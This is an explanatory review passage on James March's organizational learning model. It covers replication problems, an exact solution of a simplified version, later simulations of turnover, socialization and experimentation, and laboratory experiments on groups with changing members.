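March's article describes the rules of his model in words and graphs the results, but it does not include the program that produced them. If the program departed from the description, the graphs come from a different model than the one readers have in mind. Several researchers have since re-implemented the model, and Jo has used equations instead of a program to study a much smaller version.

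### Rebuilding the model from the article

Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, tried to reproduce March's graphs with a new program written only from the text of his article. Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, recalls that the attempt failed. The two then got the original program from March and found three features that his article omitted or contradicted. When they removed these features, March's findings became more pronounced.

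According to its abstract, the 2019 article evaluates the disparities, but neither the abstract nor Chanda's later summary lists them, gives the effect of each, or mentions a separate test of turnover. Chanda and colleagues also worked from March's article and saw his program only afterwards. They judged that all its undocumented features conflicted with his theoretical assumptions. Dropping these features accounted for minor differences between their numbers and March's, but those numbers came from organizations without turnover. For runs with newcomers, they referred readers to other work, including Chanda and Ray's *Optimal exploration and exploitation* (2015), whose main finding is that several combinations of exploration and exploitation do equally well.

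There is good evidence that March's results on learning rates survive the correction, but only indirect evidence that his results on turnover do. If fast socialization does more harm in a closed organization under the corrected program, newcomers may have more damage to repair, and the gain from turnover could be larger than March reported. This is only a guess until somebody runs the corrected program with turnover.

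Published descriptions of the model show how easily such disparities arise. March's article counts the superior members who differ from the code, minus those who do not. Rodan, who had March's program, instead gives a formula based on the majority's margin. The two rules agree when the code and all the superior members have an opinion. But suppose the code's entry is blank, the superior group splits six to four, and p2 = 0.1. All ten members differ from a blank entry, so March's wording gives a 65 percent chance that the code adopts the majority view. Rodan's formula uses the margin of two and gives 19 percent. Jo restates the original rule without mentioning the margin, which would make the chance 10 percent.

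These differences may have nothing to do with the three features in March's program. They matter most early in a run, when the code still has blanks to fill, and much less when newcomers correct an established code. At that stage the superior group is often a single half-taught recruit, and all three rules give her the same chance, p2, of changing a wrong entry to her own answer.

### Whether authors should have to publish their programs

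Chanda (2021) argues that journals should not require authors to release their programs. A researcher who starts from the original program has to translate it back into sentences and compare them with the article. Chanda thinks this invites mistakes, because the program has already shaped how the researcher reads the text. She may skip a sentence in the article that has no counterpart in the program, dismiss an unexplained block of the program as a technical detail, or accept the program's reading of an ambiguous sentence without noticing others. A researcher who starts from the text has no program to guide her reading. If her graphs differ from the published ones, she has to reread the article. She may give up, but that only leaves the model unverified.

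Chanda thinks a faulty model is almost certain to fail this test. That seems too strong, since two programs can produce similar graphs from different rules, especially if the rules give different results only at settings that nobody graphed. But his worry about starting from the original program is reasonable, because a researcher who has it may carry over its undocumented features. The same worry applies to Rodan's report that his base model replicated March's results.

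Chanda and Miller's experience is also an argument for disclosure. Without March's program, they would have known that something was wrong, but not what. They got it because March was willing to share it, and he died the year before their article appeared. The article's abstract calls public disclosure necessary but not sufficient, and recommends rebuilding a model from its description before consulting the program. Chanda's later paper accepts that the program can help locate a fault, but argues that if journals have to choose, they should commit to publishing failed replications, though there is no obvious reason they can't do both.

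*The code is the model* takes nearly the opposite position, that the program is the best statement of an agent-based model and descriptions in words are only documentation. On this view, March's three undocumented features were part of his model. But most people who cite him know the model from the article, so they would still have been citing a different model.

Both kinds of check are uncommon, and by that standard March's model has had unusually close attention. Janssen (2017), in *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models*, reviewed 2,367 articles published between 1990 and 2014 and found that about 10 percent made the program available. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, wrote that, apart from a few classics, nobody but the original developer had replicated most agent-based models. Huang cites a search of six prominent journals in which nine of 348 articles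 on such models were attempts to replicate an existing one.

### An exact solution of a smaller model

Jo's simplified organization has one question to answer instead of 30, and the code and every member always hold either the right answer or the wrong one. Each period, every member adopts the code's answer with probability p1. If the code is wrong and at least one member is right, the code adopts the right answer with probability p2, regardless of how many members are right.

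When there is only one question, a member can outscore the code only if the member is right and the code is wrong. So the code never copies a mistake, and once it is right about an unchanging fact, it stays right. But in March's model, the superior group can make the code drop a correct belief.

The simplification makes it possible to use a master equation, which keeps track of how likely an organization is to be in each of its possible states. A state here consists of the code's answer and the number of members who are right. The equation says:

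probability of a state next period = the sum, over all states now, of (probability of that state × chance of moving from it to the new one)

An organization with 40 members has only 82 states, so a computer can calculate exact probabilities by applying the equation repeatedly. March's organization has 1,530 beliefs, including the code's, each with three possible values, so its number of states has more than 700 digits.

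In the simplest case that Jo solves, nobody joins or leaves, and the code and all the members are wrong except for one dissenter. In any period, the code learns from her with probability p2, and everyone eventually ends up right. If the code fails to learn and she adopts its answer, which has probability p1(1 - p2), the error is permanent. Otherwise nothing has changed and the next period offers the same chances. Adding up the chances of success over all periods gives:

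final knowledge = p2 / (p1 + p2 - p1p2)

Knowledge here is the probability of being right, so a guess scores one-half. At p2 = 0.5, the organization ends up right 91 percent of the time with slow socialization (p1 = 0.1) and 53 percent with fast socialization (p1 = 0.9). The number of members makes no difference because only one of them knows anything the code can use.

Jo also solves a case with two dissenters who can learn at different speeds. With p2 = 0.5, his formula gives final knowledge of 76 percent if both have p1 = 0.5, and 91 percent if one has p1 = 0.9 and the other 0.1. This supports March's finding that a mixed organization does better than a uniform one with the same average learning rate.

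Jo's formula contradicts one of March's results. March found that a faster-learning code reduced final knowledge when socialization was fast, but in Jo's formula a faster code always increases it. Jo's code has no blank entries and cannot copy a mistake, so it loses nothing by learning quickly. The disagreement is therefore consistent with the idea that hasty early guesses caused the harm in March's runs.

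Jo simulated the simplified model, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting in the closed organization, and the results matched the equations. This confirms his mathematics but provides no evidence about March's program.

### Turnover in the exact solution

Jo solves the turnover case only for an organization with a single member. In each period, a newcomer with a random answer replaces that member with probability p3. Jo gives the member's long-run chance of being right. The same transition probabilities also give the code's chance of being right at period 20, which is closer to what March graphed. In the table, p2 is 0.5, the code starts out wrong, and the member starts out right.

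| Turnover rate | Code right at period 20, fast socialization | Code right at period 20, slow socialization | Member right in the long run, fast socialization | Member right in the long run, slow socialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 91% | 53% | 91% |
| 1% | 55% | 91% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 71% | 94% | 95% | 74% |
| 50% | 96% | 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 100% | over 99% | over 99% | 50% | 50% |

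Without turnover, the organization can get stuck on the wrong answer, but with any turnover the code eventually gets it right. So the member's long-run knowledge jumps as soon as turnover rises above zero, then falls as turnover increases further. The best rate for long-run knowledge is therefore the smallest one above zero, but a very small rate can take a very long time to work. If the code and the member are both wrong and socialization is fast, the code takes about 380 periods on average to correct itself at 1 percent turnover, and about 39 at 10 percent.

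March's contrast between fast and slow socialization appears in the member's long-run knowledge. Compared with no turnover, any turnover rate below about 94 percent improves that knowledge when socialization is fast, but only rates below about 2 percent do when it is slow. The exact numbers depend on the starting beliefs. The asymmetry arises because a closed organization that teaches slowly usually gets the answer right, and newcomers take a long time to learn it.

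In the table, the code's knowledge rises with turnover all the way to 100 percent, even with slow socialization, where March found that turnover reduced it. In a one-question world, a newcomer who guesses right outscores a wrong code as soon as she arrives, whereas in March's model she would first need to be taught. The simplified model therefore can't test March's claim that excessive turnover damages the code.

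Jo finds a case that looks like March's. After two periods, with p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.6, the member's knowledge rises and then falls as turnover increases, whereas with p1 = 0.4 it only falls. He calls this consistent with March's turnover graph, but the support is weak. The rise is only from 51 percent to 52 percent, at a turnover rate of about 42 percent, and it is in the member's knowledge, whereas March's peak was in the code's. At March's own fast setting (p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.5), Jo's formula has the member's knowledge rising from 46 percent to 50 percent all the way to complete replacement, because the code starts out wrong and a recruit who guesses does better than one who has learned from it.

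The case for an intermediate optimum is stronger when the facts change. Jo lets the program draw the true answer afresh with probability v in each period. Half of these draws leave the answer as it was, so v is twice March's turbulence rate, p4. For p1 = p2 = 0.5, the turnover rate that maximizes the member's long-run knowledge is:

best p3 = (√(2v(v + 3)(3v + 1)) - v² - 3v) / (2 + 3v - v²)

The best turnover rate rises with turbulence, although the knowledge achieved at that rate tends to fall. March's turbulence runs used the same learning rates and p4 = 0.02, so v is 0.04 and the best turnover rate is about 19 percent. The member is then right about 69 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent at 10 percent turnover and 50 percent with none. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having some turnover rather than from finding the exact optimum. The 19 percent figure should not be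 applied to larger groups, because at 10 percent turnover a group of 50 gets five newcomers per period, while Jo's organization gets one every ten periods.

### How far the turnover result depends on the program

Jo points out that the order of teaching and replacement affects the results. He puts teaching first, so the latest arrivals are still untaught when the program measures what members know. If replacement came first, every newcomer would get a round of teaching before the measurement, and the unsocialized share would be multiplied by 1 - p1. At 10 percent turnover, it would drop from 11 percent to about 1 percent with fast socialization, but only from 53 percent to 47 percent with slow. Swapping the two steps could therefore remove most of the loss in average member knowledge that turnover causes when socialization is fast.

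The change would hardly affect the code, which learns almost nothing from untaught newcomers. In the fixed-code calculation for a group of 50, the expected number of members who outscore the code would rise by about a ninth, because nobody would leave between arriving and being taught.

Newcomers can restart learning in an organization that has converged, and this matters a great deal when the facts change. This is the most secure part of the turnover result, and March's program, Walker's reconstruction and Jo's equations all support it despite their different rules. The gain from moderate turnover in a fast organization facing fixed facts also has a clear mechanism, and Rodan found gains from low turnover too, though he had March's program to work from.

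The finding that high turnover harms the code, and that almost any turnover harms it when socialization is slow, has weaker support. In the slow organization, the result depends on stopping at period 20. It cannot be tested with Jo's equations, and it is unclear from the summaries of Chanda and Miller's work whether it survives without the three undocumented features. Someone could check this with little effort by running the version built from the article at both socialization rates, across the full range of turnover, for 20 periods and for 200, and then restoring March's three features one at a time.

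## Later simulations that change March's assumptions

Rodan ran his version of the model for 200 periods instead of March's 20. His results help show how much of the turnover finding depends on stopping early. Other researchers have let members learn from one another, removed the code, allowed the organization to grow, or let people test beliefs for themselves. In some of these models, newcomers are much less useful than in March's.

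### The best turnover rate over a longer run

Rodan kept March's 50 members and 30 facts and averaged each setting over 80 runs. He varied turnover from none to complete replacement each period, at socialization rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In a stable world, the members' average knowledge score was between 0.7 and 0.82 without turnover. It peaked at a turnover rate of about 1 percent per period and declined at higher rates. In a changing world, the score was about zero without turnover, rose as turnover increased, and fell back to zero when every member was replaced each period.

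Rodan reports that the best turnover rate, compared with none, raised knowledge by an average of 8 percent in the stable world and 42 percent in the changing one. Since knowledge in the changing world started from about zero, these are almost certainly points on the knowledge scale, or rises of about 0.08 and 0.42. The second gain is especially large because Rodan's facts changed slowly. Each had a 1 percent chance per period of being redrawn, and half of those draws left it unchanged, so facts reversed at a quarter of the rate in March's turbulence runs. But even slow change does serious damage to a closed organization over 200 periods, because a set of beliefs that nobody revises keeps only about 13 percent of its score.

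An optimum of 1 percent is much lower than the 10 percent turnover in March's turbulence runs, partly because of the length of the run. At 1 percent, about 100 newcomers join over 200 periods. The same number join over 20 periods at 10 percent, but at the lower rate the code has much longer to learn from each of them.

The other reason is that March graphed the code's knowledge, while Rodan graphed knowledge averaged over all members, including newcomers who have not learned much yet. With a fixed code and a socialization rate of 0.5, turnover of 1 percent leaves the average member about 2 percent short of the code's knowledge, while turnover of 10 percent leaves the average member 18 percent short. A modest improvement in the code can make up for the 2 percent loss but not the 18 percent loss. The best rate for the code may therefore be well above 1 percent, and Rodan's optimum does not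 contradict March's graph. Rodan's longer runs do qualify another of March's findings. Over 20 periods, turnover always lowered the average member's knowledge, but over 200 periods a little turnover raised it.

At very low turnover (below about 0.3 percent in the stable world and 0.1 percent in the changing one), Rodan's organizations knew less the faster they taught, as March had found. Above about 3 percent in the stable world and 10 percent in the changing one, the organizations that taught fastest knew the most.

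When many newcomers are arriving, the organization has plenty of disagreement even if it teaches them quickly, so slow teaching mostly keeps people ignorant for longer. At 3 percent turnover, with a fixed code, the average member is about 24 percent short of the code's knowledge if socialization is slow and 3 percent short if it is fast. The slow organization's code would have to score about 27 percent higher than the fast one's for its members to know as much on average.

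The best turnover rate was about ten times higher with fast socialization than with slow. The formula for the unsocialized share (s) suggests why. It can be rearranged as:

p3 / (1 - p3) = p1 × s / (1 - s)

Suppose an organization does best when about 10 percent of newcomers' original differences survive among its members. It then needs turnover of 1.1 percent if p1 is 0.1, and 9.1 percent if p1 is 0.9. The ratio between these rates is close to Rodan's, though the calculation assumes that the ideal share is the same at both speeds, and it may not be. A recommended turnover rate is therefore of little use unless we also know how fast the organization teaches.

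Rodan also made many runs with randomly chosen settings, to check that his results didn't depend on a few convenient choices. He then estimated how parts of the model affect one another. Turnover directly lowered members' average knowledge, but it also increased the variety of their beliefs, which was associated with a better-informed superior group. He assumed straight-line relationships, so his estimates can't locate a peak, but both effects are in the direction March's explanation requires.

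### Who may change the code

Rodan tried several ways of choosing the superior group, which he called the policy-making elite.

Rodan varied the probability that the program would choose members by seniority, taking those who had served longer than average instead of those who scored higher than the code. In a stable world, knowledge declined only slightly as the program relied more on seniority, because long-serving members had learned from a fairly accurate code. But when seniority was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing, because long service indicates knowledge only if the code is accurate, and the code becomes accurate only if accurate members influence it. In a changing world, knowledge fell steadily as reliance on seniority increased, because some of what senior members had learned was out of date.

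A seniority rule also makes poor use of turnover. When socialization is fast, the newcomers most useful to the code have much shorter tenure than average, so a strict seniority rule would exclude them until they had lost their better beliefs.

Rodan next let members' past scores count as well as their current ones. The more the past counted, the less the organization learned, and it learned nothing when past and present counted equally. The decline was steeper in worlds that changed faster, since a member may owe her good record to beliefs that are no longer true. Counting past scores probably also puts recruits at a disadvantage, because a newcomer's first scores are close to zero and would keep her average down even after her current score passed the code's.

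This result needs some caution because the program measures each member's knowledge without error. In real organizations, one recent success may be luck, and people look at long records partly to average the luck out. The simulation has no such luck, so a long record is out of date without being more reliable. Rodan acknowledged that his model does not address how managers could be confident about promoting people on so little evidence. He also thought many people would find it troubling to work somewhere that promoted and demoted them so often.

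Reputations can outlast the knowledge that earned them, even when nobody keeps a formal record. *Effects of sticky reputation in organizational learning* (Alabyan, 2025) adds this to March's model by giving some members expert status, which they keep until the next re-evaluation. During that time, they influence their colleagues more strongly than the code does. Alabyan found that experts could help stabilize what the organization knew, but only if their influence was well calibrated and their promotion well timed. Even moderate changes in the outside world did long-term damage.

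Finally, Rodan varied the score a member had to beat to join the superior group. The best threshold was just below the code's own score in a stable world and slightly above it in a changing one. In the changing world, knowledge collapsed when the threshold fell below the code's score. Rodan had not expected such a sharp drop. His explanation was that the organization learns only when people who know more than the code revise it.

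The voting rule may explain why the drop is so sharp. Members who have converged on the code have the same score as the code, so a slightly lower threshold admits nearly all of them at once, and they vote for the beliefs already in the code. A newcomer who would have been the only voter under March's rule could then face 49 colleagues who disagree with her.

### Where the organization keeps its knowledge

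In March's model, the code keeps everything it has learned from a member after she leaves. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, changed the model so that the code can't preserve everything members know. They gave each member a location, let members learn directly from one another, and made some knowledge tacit, meaning that nobody can write it into the code. For example, a surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on a stitch is tacit, and a trainee has to learn it from someone who has it.

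As Walker describes the model, half of the beliefs were tacit. Members learned first from their neighbors and searched more widely when they thought their neighbors had nothing left to teach them. Unrestricted searching made everyone's beliefs so similar that learning from the code became unnecessary.

Calantone and colleagues also studied turnover and wrote that their results "qualify and extend" March's conclusions, but they did not state in their abstract what effect turnover had. Judging from the model's rules, it could have two opposing effects. Direct learning gives a newcomer's better belief another way to spread, because a neighbor can copy it before the code adopts it. But departures can now destroy knowledge. Suppose only three members hold a correct tacit belief. With turnover of 10 percent per period, there is a 28 percent chance that all three have left after ten periods, taking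 the belief with them if nobody else has learned it.

Carley's *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992) goes further, using a separate model in which the organization's memory consists of what its members remember and who advises whom. The organization faces a stream of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for one person to have or understand all the relevant information. Members decide based on their own past experience. In the simulations, teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover harmed hierarchies less, particularly when people could not divide the problem into parts to solve separately.

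Blanco-Fernández, Leitner and Rausch (2024), in *Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination*, cite Carley's article as evidence that turnover reduces both learning and performance. This conflicts with March's result less than it seems to, because newcomers contribute different things in the two models. March's newcomers arrive with beliefs about most of the facts, and some of those beliefs correct the code. Carley's members contribute experience of past problems, so replacing an experienced member with a less experienced one is mostly a loss. Which model fits better depends on the work. A newcomer to a hospital ward may be right that a routine is pointless, but she lacks years of experience with that ward's patients.

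People who stay can lose knowledge too. Miller and Martignoni (2016), in *Organizational learning with forgetting*, let members forget and found that slower learning was no longer always better. Forgetting removes single beliefs rather than everything a person knows, but like turnover, it means the organization has to keep repeating its teaching. In Rodan's runs, fast socialization stopped being harmful once enough newcomers were arriving, and something similar may happen when members forget.

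### Replacing people or letting them experiment

Both Rodan and Walker let members experiment, which gives the organization a source of new beliefs other than newcomers.

Rodan compared three rules for when a member could replace her belief with a random guess. Under the first, she could guess on any question. Under the second, she could guess only where the code had no position, and under the third, only where she had no opinion herself. Free guessing worked better than either restricted rule, even though the restricted rules protect established knowledge. In a changing world with slow socialization, organizations reached a knowledge score of only about 0.12 when members guessed where they had no opinion, and less than 0.10 when they guessed where the code had none. With fast socialization, neither restricted rule provided any benefit.

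The restrictions fail because they forbid experiments on settled questions, which is where an organization's remaining errors are once it has converged. They also allow very few experiments. In a stable world with fast socialization, when members tried to experiment at every opportunity, the rule based on the code's positions permitted only about one attempt in 150.

Newcomers don't have this problem, because they arrive with their own opinions on settled questions and don't need permission to hold them. Rodan suggested that organizations could get a similar effect by asking individuals or teams to systematically rediscover what everyone believes they already know. He also found that too much free guessing could be harmful, because people who often experiment keep discarding correct beliefs.

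Walker compared experiments with turnover in a network that has no code. The model builds on *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (2006), in which members judge one another's performance and imitate those who do better. In Walker's version, 50 members work in ten teams of five, and the number of links between teams varies. In each period, a member may adopt the majority view among those of her contacts who know more than she does. The outcome is members' average knowledge over the whole run of 100 periods, so an organization that learns slowly scores lower even if it ends up well informed.

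When facts changed and nobody left, giving every belief a 1 percent chance per period of changing at random improved knowledge, unless members copied one another very slowly. When turnover was 10 percent, these random changes improved knowledge only if members adopted their better-informed contacts' views at a rate of about 0.5 or more. At lower rates, the random changes made almost no difference, presumably because newcomers already supplied enough variety.

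Walker concluded that a little experimentation is better than turnover, but the comparison was uneven because experiments changed about 15 of the members' 1,500 beliefs per period, while turnover redrew about 150. The runs also show the effect of adding experiments to turnover more clearly than they show which works better alone. A fairer test would have experimentation and turnover change the same number of beliefs, and compare each with doing neither.

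Experiments should still be more efficient, because an experienced member who changes one belief keeps everything else she knows. If she and her colleagues had all agreed and her new belief is right, she immediately knows more than they do, and they can learn from her. A newcomer first has to learn most of what they know, and may lose her useful differences while learning it.

Walker also described individual experimentation as essentially free for the organization, since nobody has to recruit or train a replacement. This holds in the model because a bad guess lowers one person's score only slightly, and others copy it only if she still knows more than they do. Walker accepted that the argument applies only if real experiments carry negligible risks, and that employees might need to feel safe before they tried anything new or told colleagues about it. In other runs, with a 10 percent chance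 of change per belief, experimentation did serious harm unless members also learned from a constantly updated code.

Partly separating teams can also preserve some disagreement without anyone leaving. In Walker's larger organizations, which had 140 members and no code or experiments, completely isolated teams did badly because good beliefs could not spread. Members knew more when about a tenth of the links within teams were replaced by links to other teams, and slightly less when half were.

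### Growing organizations and changing teams

In 1991, the organization theorists Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published a simulation that, unlike March's, included growth. According to Walker, they varied how fast an organization grew and how closely its recruits matched its culture. Some settings imitated a fast-growing entrepreneurial firm, and others a Japanese firm with intensive socialization and very little turnover.

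In their book *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll (2021) present the approach with a model of hiring, socialization and departures. They argue that socialization alone can't explain how an organization maintains its culture, because entry, exit and growth play a central part.

Their model measures how fully members have absorbed the culture, so it can't show whether newcomers make an organization better informed. A member of March's organization who had adopted all of the code's mistakes would count as a success on that measure. The model is more useful for studying how an organization passes on its beliefs than whether those beliefs are correct.

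*The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, by Carroll and Harrison, also treats influence differently. Every member influences every other, and the strength of that influence changes with how culturally similar the two are. If people listen more to those who resemble them, as seems likely, a newcomer has the least influence on the colleagues whose beliefs differ most from hers. March's code, by contrast, learns from a newcomer however unusual her beliefs are, as long as she scores higher than the code does.

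One can extend the unsocialized share to a growing group in March's model, again with a fixed code. Suppose nobody leaves and the group grows by a fraction g in each period. Existing members keep a fraction 1 - p1 of their differences, and recruits bring all of theirs, so:

next period's s = ((1 - p1) × s + g) / (1 + g)

The share settles at:

s = g / (p1 + g)

At 10 percent growth per period, this gives a gap of 10 percent with fast socialization and 50 percent with slow socialization. At 10 percent turnover, the gaps are 11 and 53 percent, so growth leaves the average member about as far behind the code as turnover does.

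Unlike turnover, growth keeps all the original members. After 20 periods of 10 percent growth, an organization that started with 50 members has about 336, including all 50 founders. With 10 percent turnover instead, only about six founders would remain. Growth therefore loses none of the knowledge that exists only in people's heads, which makes it less dangerous than turnover in an organization like Carley's. But the formula assumes that members learn equally fast however many recruits arrive, and a large intake could overwhelm the people who have to teach them.

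Blanco-Fernández and colleagues studied a different kind of change, in which an organization periodically re-forms a team from a larger population. Selection depends on signals from the candidates, so new members are not drawn at random as March's newcomers are. The team's task consists of several decisions, and the best choice on one can depend on the choices on others.

One simulation study compared teams whose members decided independently, decided in sequence, or communicated directly. Changing a team's membership could help more when members communicated directly or decided in sequence than when they decided independently, though the results also depended on the task's complexity and how much individuals learned. Individual learning sometimes had negative effects, which only direct communication could prevent.

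March's model leaves out the need for coordination because its facts are independent. A correct belief about one fact is worth the same whatever else a member believes. In a task with connected decisions, a newcomer's good idea about one part can make another part worse unless her colleagues adjust. An engineer who improves an engine by making it heavier may spoil the aircraft if nobody tells the people designing the wings. In such work, an organization needs both to recognize a good idea and to fit it into the rest of what it does.

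### Which assumptions the benefit depends on

Changing an assumption can undermine the case for turnover by preventing newcomers' better beliefs from influencing anyone, by making departures more harmful, or by giving the organization another way to correct itself. The table's entries on how seniority and tacit knowledge affect the benefit from newcomers are inferences from how the models work, because the published results described here do not isolate those effects.

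| Feature of the organization | Preserves the benefit of turnover | Reduces or removes it | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who influences shared beliefs | Those who know most now | Those who have served longest, or almost everyone | Rodan |
| Speed of teaching | Fast enough for the rate of arrival | Slow, with many people leaving | Rodan |
| Where knowledge is stored | A code that outlasts its members | The experience or tacit knowledge of those who leave | Carley; Calantone and colleagues |
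| Other sources of new beliefs | None, or only on unsettled questions | Free experimentation on settled questions | Rodan; Walker |
| Connections between decisions | Few, or members coordinate | Many, and members decide alone | Blanco-Fernández and colleagues |

The rule about influence matters most, because if an organization gives no weight to who is right, newcomers with better beliefs can't improve it at any turnover rate. When knowledge is stored in people, newcomers may still correct some errors, but the organization must weigh that gain against the knowledge it loses when others leave. An organization that already tests its settled beliefs through experiments needs newcomers' ideas less, even if those ideas are just as good, so it has less reason to replace people who know its work.

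## Laboratory experiments with changing groups

March's model treats a newcomer the same as an equally well-informed veteran. In a real group, a newcomer who knows more than the others may go unheard, or may give up her view before anyone asks for it. Psychologists have studied this since 1961 by giving small groups a task and replacing members while the group works. Most of these groups have three or four people, so replacing one person means 33 or 25 percent turnover, well above the 10 percent in March's turbulence runs.

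### How long a planted belief lasts

In a dark room, a stationary point of light seems to drift. People asked how far it moved have no reference point, so they rely on one another's estimates. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion in the first of a small line of experiments on groups with changing members. They formed groups of two to four people, some of them collaborators posing as ordinary participants, and had the collaborators report movements of 15 or 16 inches. People without collaborators among them reported about 4 inches. The experimenters then replaced the collaborators one by one with real participants, and kept replacing members after the last collaborator had left.

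MacNeil and Sherif (1976) report in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* that the estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every version of the experiment, and that adding collaborators made little clear difference. Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) stress in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* that some exaggeration still persisted for several replacements after the collaborators had gone.

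MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted belief had been too odd to last, because the collaborators' estimates had varied by only one inch, while ordinary estimates spread over about 7. They repeated the experiment with groups of four, replacing one member after each round of 30 spoken estimates per person. In some groups the collaborators' estimates ranged from 9 to 15 inches, and in others from 15 to 21. The table shows how often the newest member's estimates fell within the planted range after all the collaborators had left.

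| Round without collaborators | Planted range 9–15 inches | Planted range 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 55% |
| 2 | 82% | 23% |
| 4 | 70% | 5% |
| 6 | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | 25% | 0% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the group by round 4 had sat with a collaborator. Yet in the groups with the milder exaggeration, 70 percent of the newest member's estimates were still in the planted range. These newcomers gave up most of their differences within one round, which in March's terms is fast socialization.

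They did not give up quite all of them. Over the eight rounds, an average of 55 percent of the newest member's estimates fell in the milder range, compared with 61 percent for the group as a whole. Jacobs and Campbell had explained the decay by proposing that each newcomer settled slightly closer to the natural level than the people who taught him, and then helped to teach the next one. Members in March's model could not do this because they never observe the facts.

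The natural level was also wrong, because the light never moved and the correct estimate was zero. Groups without collaborators settled on 4 or 5 inches and passed that estimate on to newcomers with little change. Replacing members gradually reduced the error that the collaborators had planted, but not the error that every newcomer brought with him. Chanda and colleagues found a similar weakness in March's model when they started all its members with too many wrong beliefs.

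This experiment is weak evidence about the effect of turnover. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition, and no group with a planted belief kept the same members throughout, so the belief might have faded even if no one had been replaced. They also noted that their participants had little personal stake in the answer, and that people can keep political or religious attitudes for generations after circumstances have changed.

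### Groups that can see what pays

In Baum and colleagues' experiment, groups could learn from experience which of two choices earned more. Four students at a time chose between solving an anagram on a red card and one on a blue card. Solving a red anagram earned each student 10 cents, while solving a blue one earned each 25 cents but was followed by a compulsory pause of one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. An anagram took about a minute, so with a three-minute pause, a blue one earned 25 cents in four minutes, when red anagrams would have earned about 40.

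Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a newcomer took the empty seat. Sessions lasted 10 to 15 such generations, with six sessions for each length of pause and 278 students in all. Blue was attractive at first, and most sessions had at least one early generation that chose only blue. But with the three-minute pause, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the two-minute pause, the groups generally preferred red, though two later swung back towards blue for a time. With the one-minute pause, blue was the better choice, but the groups' preference for it was weak and kept changing.

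The groups settled on the better choice more reliably when it noticeably raised their earnings. With the longest pause, each person earned about 52 cents more per generation by choosing only red instead of only blue, and with the shortest pause, about 14 cents less. Random variation in how fast people solved the anagrams could easily hide the 14-cent difference.

Newcomers may have contributed little to the improvement. In the sessions with longer pauses, groups tended to change color during or just after a burst of discussion about strategy, and members who had already been through several pauses had more information than someone who had just arrived. Every group had the same rate of replacement, so the experiment cannot show whether a stable group would have found the answer sooner.

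The experiment does show how readily groups teach. Everyone had to agree on a color before the group could earn anything, and members began instructing newcomers almost as soon as the newcomers sat down. Some of what they taught was false, such as that the pause lasted five minutes. Baum and colleagues called these claims myths. They made up about 10 percent of members' statements to newcomers with the two- and three-minute pauses, and 4 percent with the one-minute pause. The researchers suspected that exaggeration helped to win newcomers' agreement, though they had not recorded how much newcomers resisted. A group can therefore pass on a good practice along with a bad reason for it, and people who believe the bad reason may be slower to notice when the practice stops working.

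When teaching a newcomer, members sometimes chose the less popular color once, at the start of a generation, to show what would happen. They did so in 13 of the 72 generations with the three-minute pause. Baum and colleagues noted that an occasional choice like this would have revealed any change in the payoffs. So a newcomer who knows nothing useful may still prompt the group to retest a settled belief. Newcomers in March's model never prompt a retest, because they accept the code's beliefs without a demonstration.

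Weick and Gilfillan (1971), whose work MacNeil and Sherif describe, compared practices that took different amounts of effort. Groups of three had to choose numbers that added up to a target, without conferring. At least 25 procedures would have worked, and the experimenters assigned each group either an easy one or a complicated one. Groups with complicated procedures had switched to easier ones by the fourth of 11 generations, while groups with easy procedures kept them to the end. The experimenters explained the procedure to each newcomer themselves, which probably helped the easy ones last. But the complicated ones disappeared despite the same help, so group members seem to have questioned an inherited practice mainly when it took more effort than necessary.

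### When the newcomer has the answer

A 2026 study in *Communications Psychology* by Phlegar, del Rosario, Dumitru and West tested more directly whether groups use what newcomers know. Teams of three met in a text chatroom to choose one of four applicants for a job as a pilot. Two members had first spent five minutes discussing what makes a good pilot, while the third watched a nature video. All three then read the same notes, which made the best applicant look like the worst. One of them had extra notes that corrected this impression. In a preliminary test, 75 percent of people who saw all the notes preferred the best applicant.

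Across the 370 teams, 28.7 percent of those where one of the original pair had the extra notes chose correctly, compared with 15 percent of those where the newcomer had them. Choosing at random would have succeeded 25 percent of the time. Teams with an informed newcomer did worse than chance because the shared notes pointed away from the right answer and the newcomer seldom changed the result.

Teams failed more than 70 percent of the time even when an insider had the notes, so being new is only part of the problem. Groups often neglect information that only one member has. March's superior-group rule would have given the newcomer and the insider equal influence, but teams succeeded about half as often when the notes were with the newcomer, who had known the others for five minutes less.

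Impressive credentials did not clearly help teams choose correctly. The researchers gave every participant a made-up test score, in either the 40th or the 80th percentile, and showed it to the team. Teams chose correctly 23.5 percent of the time when the member with the extra notes had the high score and 16 percent when that member had the low one. The data are compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

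These percentages do not show whether newcomers kept quiet or their colleagues ignored them. Newcomers with the extra notes reported more disagreement about the task than newcomers without them, which suggests that at least some spoke up. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. They also tested only newcomers joining a pair, which may be harder to break into than a larger group, but they doubted that this explained the result because other researchers had found similar penalties for people joining larger teams.

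Hayashi (2023), in *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, found what looks like the opposite. In experiments with 231 psychology students and several conversational agents (computer programs that took part in the discussion), a member with a new perspective changed the majority's view more if they had just arrived than if they had been there from the start. The results may differ because the programs let Hayashi control the conversation, so the new perspective was probably stated clearly, whereas Phlegar's newcomers had to decide for themselves whether to contradict two people who already knew each other. If so, groups may be more open to newcomers' views than newcomers' reluctance to speak up would suggest.

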